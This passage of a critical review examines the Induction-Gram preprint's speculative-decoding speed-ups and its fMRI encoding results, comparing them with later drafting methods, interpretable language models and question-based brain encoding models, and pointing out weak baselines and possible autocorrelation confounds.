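| LLaMA2-13B | A40 | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| LLaMA2-13B | A40 | Fuzzy matching | 2.11 | 1.87 |
| LLaMA2-13B | H100s | LLaMA2-7B | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| LLaMA2-13B | H100s | Fuzzy matching | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| LLaMA2-70B | H100s | LLaMA2-7B | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| LLaMA2-70B | H100s | Fuzzy matching | 2.27 | 2.13 |

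The best result is for LLaMA2-70B on BabyLM, where the average time per token falls from 71.2 to 31.4 milliseconds. Fuzzy matching is better in every comparison except LLaMA2-13B on the Pile, where TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, is the better draft model.

Some of these comparisons use weak baselines. LLaMA2-7B is more than half the size of LLaMA2-13B, which makes it too slow to be a sensible draft model for the larger one. Kim and colleagues didn't test TinyLLaMA with LLaMA2-70B, where it might have done better than LLaMA2-7B. The BabyLM timings also come from only six prompts. The reported margins of error cover repeated runs, so they are little help in predicting the timings on other prompts.

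As a drafter, the full Induction-Gram speeds up decoding less than its context-only part does. With OpenWebText as the corpus, it speeds up LLaMA2-70B on BabyLM by a factor of 1.70, compared with 2.27 for the context-only part, and LLaMA2-13B by 1.14, compared with 1.98. Corpus lookups apparently take more time than they save by improving the guesses. Liu and colleagues report that Infini-gram makes a prediction in under 200 milliseconds on trillion-token corpora. OpenWebText is far smaller and should be quicker to search, but even a fraction of that time is significant when the large model needs only 71 milliseconds per token.

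### Whether an accepted draft explains the output

Kim and colleagues suggest that speculative decoding also makes the large model's output partly explainable. Whenever the large model accepts a drafted token, a reader can look up the earlier passages that produced the draft.

Those passages explain the draft, but not why the large model predicted the same token. *Suffix decoding*, a related method, accepts a drafted token only if it matches the large model's top prediction (*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, 2026). In Kim and colleagues' tests, the large model also used its top prediction each time, so it would have produced the same token without the draft, possibly for a different reason. For example, if the drafter copies "Paris" from an earlier paragraph about France, the large model may have predicted it from that paragraph or from what it learned in training.

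An experiment could separate these cases by removing or altering the matched passage and checking whether the large model's prediction changes. Without such a test, an accepted draft only shows that a simple copying rule would have been enough to predict the token. That is still useful for finding passages where the large model might be copying, but rejected drafts provide no explanation, and they probably include many of the harder predictions.

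### Later work on drafting

Several newer methods also draft by searching text, usually for exact matches. *AdaPLD* (2026), for instance, reuses text from both the prompt and the model's own output without a separate draft model. *ECHO* (2026) points out that methods requiring exact matches do not generalize to new contexts.

When RACER runs out of exact matches, it finds the last place where the current token occurred and reuses the large model's list of likely next tokens from that point. It can therefore draft words that have not yet appeared in the text, which Induction-Gram's context matching cannot do. With Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, Zhang and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 2.50× for RACER across three benchmarks, compared with 1.65× for PLD, which uses exact matches in the current text, and 1.41× for REST, which searches a stored corpus.

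A trained drafter can still be better. EAGLE-3 adds a small trained network to the large model. With LLaMA3.1-8B, it beat RACER on general tasks (2.51 against 2.41) and programming (3.06 against 2.87). RACER had the higher average only because EAGLE-3 gained almost nothing on mathematics problems in Chinese.

*Trajectory-Retrieval Speculative Decoding* (Dai and Dong, 2026) presents the recent method most similar to fuzzy drafting. The method compares the last four tokens with earlier four-token stretches of the model's own output and allows one token to differ. Dai and Dong added the drafts found by this search to those of a small language model, so their results show how much the search itself contributes. On programming problems, the small model's drafts for Qwen3-8B contained 2.38 correct tokens on average, and the search added 0.17.

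Drafting tokens from the earlier output can save time on long outputs. A version that also used another retrieval method ran 8.3% faster than the small draft model alone on 1,024-token outputs and 12.4% faster on 4,096-token outputs. But searching the earlier output added little in open-ended writing. For Qwen3-8B, the resulting drafts were no better there than guesses based only on how common each token was.

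Dai and Dong also point out that copied drafts can succeed because a model is repeating itself without making progress, and they excluded such cases from one of their comparisons. Repetition could have inflated Kim and colleagues' speed-ups too, because their models always chose the most likely token, a setting in which older language models often fall into loops. Kim and colleagues' timings don't separate these loops from useful copying.

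### Later language models with readable parts

Induction-Gram narrowed the gap to GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2 (2023), which were already old or ageing when the preprint appeared. The gap to current models is certainly larger. Two papers from 2026 take different approaches to combining a readable mechanism with a stronger language model.

Godey and Artzi built copying into transformers with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Their extra component gives a weight to every earlier position and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token, much as fuzzy matching does. The difference is in how the model combines copying with its ordinary prediction:

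$$P(w) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{ordinary}}(w) + \lambda\,P_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

The model learns to set λ, the share given to copying, separately for each token, so it can vary how much it relies on copying, whereas Induction-Gram switches completely from one predictor to another. At 1.7 billion parameters, adding the copying component to a standard transformer raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.45% to 63.06%. The largest gain, from 44.5% to 46.9%, was on LAMBADA, a test in which the missing last word often appears earlier in the passage. Models with the component also relied on fewer induction heads elsewhere in the network. These results support the idea that explicit copying is useful even in a capable model, although most of that model remains opaque.

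Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, is interpretable in another way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible next token, and a reader can see exactly how much. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In scaling tests, the penalty for adding the concepts stayed small and did not grow with computing power.

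Steerling-8B and Induction-Gram were tested on different benchmarks, so their results can't be compared directly. Their transparency is limited in a similar way. Steerling-8B's last step is simple addition that anyone can check, but a large transformer determines which concepts are active, and part of the prediction bypasses the named concepts. In Induction-Gram, a much smaller network selects the passages used for the prediction, and readers see actual text as evidence instead of concept labels.

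## Tests on brain recordings: predicting fMRI responses

Kim and colleagues also applied the copying idea to brain activity. They tried to predict fMRI recordings of a person listening to stories, using interpretable features derived from the words.

The recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the brain's blood. Active tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, but only after several seconds, so the signal is a delayed and blurred record of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, here 2.6 millimeters on each side, and measures every voxel every two seconds. A speaker says about six to eight tokens in that time.

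### Encoding models and the data

An encoding model predicts each voxel's readings from features of what the person hears. The main interpretable baseline was Eng1000, from 2016. It describes a word by a list of numbers, each based on how often the word occurs with one particular other word. "Doctor", for example, would have a high number for "hospital" and a low one for "river".

Ridge regression then finds a set of weights for each voxel. If *y* is the voxel's reading at time *t* and *x* the features for that time, the weights *β* are those that minimize

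$$\sum_t (y_t - x_t \cdot \beta)^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps a model with thousands of features from fitting the noise. Because blood flow lags behind speech, the features for each reading describe the words from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured readings on stories not used to fit the regression, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

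The public dataset covers several people, but Kim and colleagues report results for only one, UTS03. They chose this subject for repeatable responses, little head movement and strong results with earlier encoding models. They analyzed 95,556 voxels, using 24 stories for training and 2 for testing. They describe the data as more than 20 hours of listening, but the training stories probably amount to much less. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in their paper on *LITcoder*, a software library for encoding models, report that each story lasts 10 to 15 minutes, so 24 would last about five hours.

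### Copying a change in brain activity

For fMRI, Kim and colleagues copied a change in the subject's brain activity instead of a token. To predict the reading at time *t*, their method estimates which words are likely to follow the text up to the previous reading. It then searches the last 1,024 words, about five minutes of speech, for the earlier reading *t\** where the likely next words were most similar. The estimates come from exact matching in the story so far.

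The next step is to look up the subject's brain activity around *t\**. Principal component analysis condenses the voxels into 100 numbers, each giving the strength of one common pattern of activity. If *R* stands for those 100 numbers, the new features are

$$R_{t^*} - R_{t^*-1}, \qquad R_{t^*} - R_{t^*-2}, \qquad R_{t^*} - R_{t^*-3}$$

The regression uses these 300 numbers alongside the Eng1000 features. Kim and colleagues describe them as the change following the match, but the formula gives the change leading up to it. Because the fMRI signal lags by several seconds, either version would mostly reflect words the subject heard before the match. The feature therefore corresponds only loosely to a copied next token.

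Three controls change only how the method picks *t\**. Random matching picks an earlier reading at random. Four-word matching looks for an earlier occurrence of the last four words. Infini-gram matching compares likely next words as before, but estimates them from OpenWebText instead of the story.

| Features | All voxels | Best-predicted 10% of voxels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eng1000 | 0.072 | 0.220 |
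| Eng1000 + random matching | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Eng1000 + four-word matching | 0.068 | 0.194 |
| Eng1000 + Infini-gram matching | 0.069 | 0.200 |
| Eng1000 + induction matching | 0.087 | 0.265 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.096 | 0.268 |

The preprint's headline gain of 20% is relative. The correlation rises from 0.072 to 0.087 over all voxels and from 0.220 to 0.265 on the best voxels. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear prediction can account for, so on the best voxels that share rises from about 5% to about 7%. Small correlations are normal in this field because much of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict.

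Induction matching trails LLaMA-2 by 1% on the best voxels and by 9% overall. The LLaMA-2 baseline could probably be stronger. It used 16 words of context, while induction matching searched 1,024, and it used the model's final layer. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT2-XL on whole passages held out from training and found that its intermediate layers predicted brain activity best. Binhuraib and colleagues likewise found that layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small worked best for the brain's language regions.

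The confidence intervals are narrow, about ±0.0005 over all voxels. They probably reflect variation across voxels, and neighboring voxels tend to respond similarly. They come from one subject, so they can't show how much the gain would vary from person to person.

### Why fuzzy matching helps so little

Fuzzy matching adds little here, although it was the better context matcher on text. Kim and colleagues tried four versions, which differed in the tokenizer and in the model used to measure similarity. The versions scored 0.076 or 0.077 over all voxels, at most 7% above Eng1000. On the best voxels, their scores ranged from 0.216, slightly below Eng1000, to 0.225.

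Kim and colleagues suggest that fMRI is too noisy and slow to show the subtle differences between responses to similar but non-identical passages. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why exact matching works so much better on the same noisy signal. Exact matches are also scarce within a single story, which should favor fuzzy matching. The version that used LLaMA2-70B to judge similarity still scored only 0.076. If the gain came from finding moments when a listener had similar expectations, a much better language model should have been good at finding them.

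### Where the gain appears

To see what kind of text benefits from matching, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the phrases on which each matching method beat the baseline by more than one standard deviation. GPT-4 described the phrases for induction matching as emotionally or narratively critical, and those for Infini-gram matching as brief and able to stand alone. This fits the intuition that induction matching follows a particular story while Infini-gram matching captures general usage.

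As a check, GPT-4 sorted the phrases into the two groups using only the descriptions. It got 61% right, compared with 50% for guessing (*p* = 0.032), which implies a test of roughly 80 to 100 phrases. The phrases came from the same two stories that GPT-4 had used to write the descriptions, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions would work on a new story. Many are also fragments, such as "my cigarettes and uh", which are hard to call narratively critical or self-contained.

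Kim and colleagues report that the improvement in prediction is scattered across the cortex but concentrates near "well-studied regions of the language network", and give the occipital face area and the intraparietal sulcus as examples. These examples are mistaken, because the core language network lies mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The occipital face area is a visual region that responds to faces, and neuroscientists usually associate the intraparietal sulcus with attention, spatial processing and number.

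If the method captured how the brain recalls earlier language, the clearest gains should be in language regions. Visual areas might also show some gain, since a listener may picture the people in a story. But a scattered gain is at least as consistent with something that affects the whole recording.

### The signal's own past

Eng1000 and LLaMA-2 features depend only on the words of the story. Induction features also contain the subject's earlier brain activity, including activity from the test story. Predicting responses to a new story therefore requires first scanning the subject as they listen to it. That may be acceptable for a brain-computer interface, where recent recordings are always available, but it makes the comparison with text-only models unequal.

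It also creates a problem because fMRI signals are autocorrelated, meaning they resemble their own recent past. If activity in a voxel was rising a few seconds ago, it is probably still above average now, whatever the person is hearing. An earlier reading could therefore improve the prediction just because it is recent.

Autocorrelation has produced misleading results in this field before. Feghhi and colleagues showed this with features that contain no information about language. Each moment in a passage gets its own feature, which also spreads a little onto neighboring moments. If a researcher assigns moments to training and test data at random, most test moments have close neighbors in the training data, and the regression can use those neighbors to estimate the test readings. These features predicted brain recordings of people reading short passages better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted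 for 81.5% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another.

Binhuraib and colleagues found similar inflation in two datasets of people listening to stories. Scores fell when they kept the test data in continuous blocks, and trimming the edges of the blocks reduced the leakage further.

Kim and colleagues avoid this error by testing on whole stories that were absent from training. However, induction matching can still bring in the recent signal, because it looks up brain readings from earlier in the test story.

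All three matching controls use the subject's earlier brain activity, yet they do slightly worse than Eng1000 alone, probably because the regression gives some weight to features that are mostly noise. This partly answers the objection, since it shows that access to earlier brain activity is not enough by itself to improve on Eng1000.

But the controls don't test recent activity specifically. Five minutes contain about 150 readings, so a random choice would fall within the last ten seconds only about 3% of the time. If induction matching chooses recent readings much more often, it could benefit from autocorrelation more than random matching does.

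Comparing next-word probabilities may favor the most recent of several occurrences of the same word, because those probabilities were computed from nearly the same text. If the text now ends in "the", and the word has occurred 20 times before in the story with a different continuation each time, exact matching gives each continuation a probability of 1/20. At the most recent earlier "the", the story contained 19 of those continuations, so the two sets of probabilities have a cosine similarity of 0.97. At a much earlier "the", when the story contained only five, the similarity is 0.5.

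This assumes that the method estimates each moment's next words from the text up to that moment. If so, induction matching automatically favors recent readings. Infini-gram matching does not, because its corpus stays the same throughout the story. This difference could explain why infini-gram matching fails. The fuzzy results count somewhat against this explanation, since fuzzy counts also build up during a story and should favor recent readings too.

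Kim and colleagues mention no rule that excludes readings close to the target. They could easily test the effect of such a rule by ignoring matches from the last 30 seconds, or they could compare each match with a random reading from about the same distance back. They could also add the induction features to LLaMA-2's features to see whether they still help when the text model is stronger.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses controls of this kind, including random features with the same autocorrelation as the real ones and real features shifted in time so that they no longer line up with the recording. It compares each language model's score with that of the best-performing control, which is a harder test than beating a random match.

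### How people handle repeated text

Some preference for recent matches might reflect how people predict words. In *Humans and Language Models Diverge When Predicting Repeating Text* (2023), Vaidya, Turek and Huth asked people to predict the next word in texts with repeated passages. People and GPT-2 made similar predictions the first time a passage appeared, but diverged once it repeated and memory could help. The researchers traced the difference to particular attention heads in a middle layer of GPT-2. When they made those heads give more weight to recent text, the model's predictions became much more like people's.

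So a transformer's induction heads can't simply be taken as a model of human memory, and better predictions of fMRI responses wouldn't by themselves show that the brain uses a similar mechanism. Recency could help induction matching either because human memory favors recent text or because the fMRI signal changes slowly. Only an experiment that controls the distance between repetitions could distinguish these explanations.

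The test recordings are not ideal for studying recall either. The subject heard each test story five or ten times, and the researchers averaged the responses to reduce noise. By the later sessions, the subject could remember the story from hearing it before, not only from the preceding five minutes.

### Encoding models built from questions

By October 2024, Eng1000 was no longer the only interpretable option. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, posted that May by Benara, Singh and colleagues, builds features from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Singh and Gao worked on both papers. The Induction-Gram preprint cites the earlier one but leaves its features out of the comparison.

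A later version of the approach uses only 35 questions. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, had a large language model answer each question, such as whether the passage describes a journey, for every short stretch of a story. A linear model then predicts each voxel's response from the answers. Its weights can be drawn as 35 maps of the brain, one for each question. According to the paper, this model outperforms existing baselines on fMRI and on electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes on the brain's surface.

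Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist, examined those claims in *Open reviews* (2026). On fMRI, the question model did better than LLaMA features in two of the three subjects, but in one of those two the advantage disappeared when the comparison used all voxels instead of 100 principal components. LLaMA was clearly better in the third subject, S03, who is apparently the same person as UTS03, the only subject in Kim and colleagues' results.

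Nastase also objected to reporting small differences as percentages. With five training stories, or about 75 minutes of data, the question model beat the best baseline by 43%, but the correlations were only around 0.02. The same caution applies to Induction-Gram's 20%, although its correlations are higher. On ECoG, the question model did poorly by itself and needed added sound features to be competitive.

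Even so, the 35-question model is now the stronger interpretable baseline for fMRI. On average it performs about as well as LLaMA features, and it needs no brain recordings from the story it is predicting. The published scores for it and induction matching come from different analyses, so a comparison on the same subjects and stories would still be useful.

The question model is also easier to interpret. With induction matching, a reader can look up the earlier passage, but the features taken from it are 300 numbers describing patterns of brain activity, with no obvious meaning in words. In the question model, a weight is at least tied to a recognizable property of the text, such as the answer to "does this describe a journey?" Nastase points out that this readability can suggest more understanding than the model provides. Other combinations of the same 35 answers would predict equally well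 but produce different maps, so a map of "journey" voxels doesn't establish that the brain represents journeys as such.

Such explanations need a separate experiment to test them, and some of the same researchers have developed one, called generative causal testing. Microsoft's project website, *automated brain explanations*, describes the method. A language model writes a story in which each paragraph is designed to fit a proposed explanation, such as that a brain area responds to descriptions of places. Researchers scan people listening to the story and check whether the area responds more to the matching paragraphs. The method recovered known maps of selectivity and suggested some new ones. Its results generally correlated positively with the question model's maps. Explanations were more accurate when the encoding model behind them predicted well and gave stable results.

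Researchers could test induction matching similarly. They could write stories that repeat a phrase after 10 seconds, one minute or four minutes, with different wording in between, and scan people hearing each story for the first time. If the brain's response to the first occurrence still helped predict its response to the repeat after four minutes, the slowness of the fMRI signal would be unlikely to explain it.
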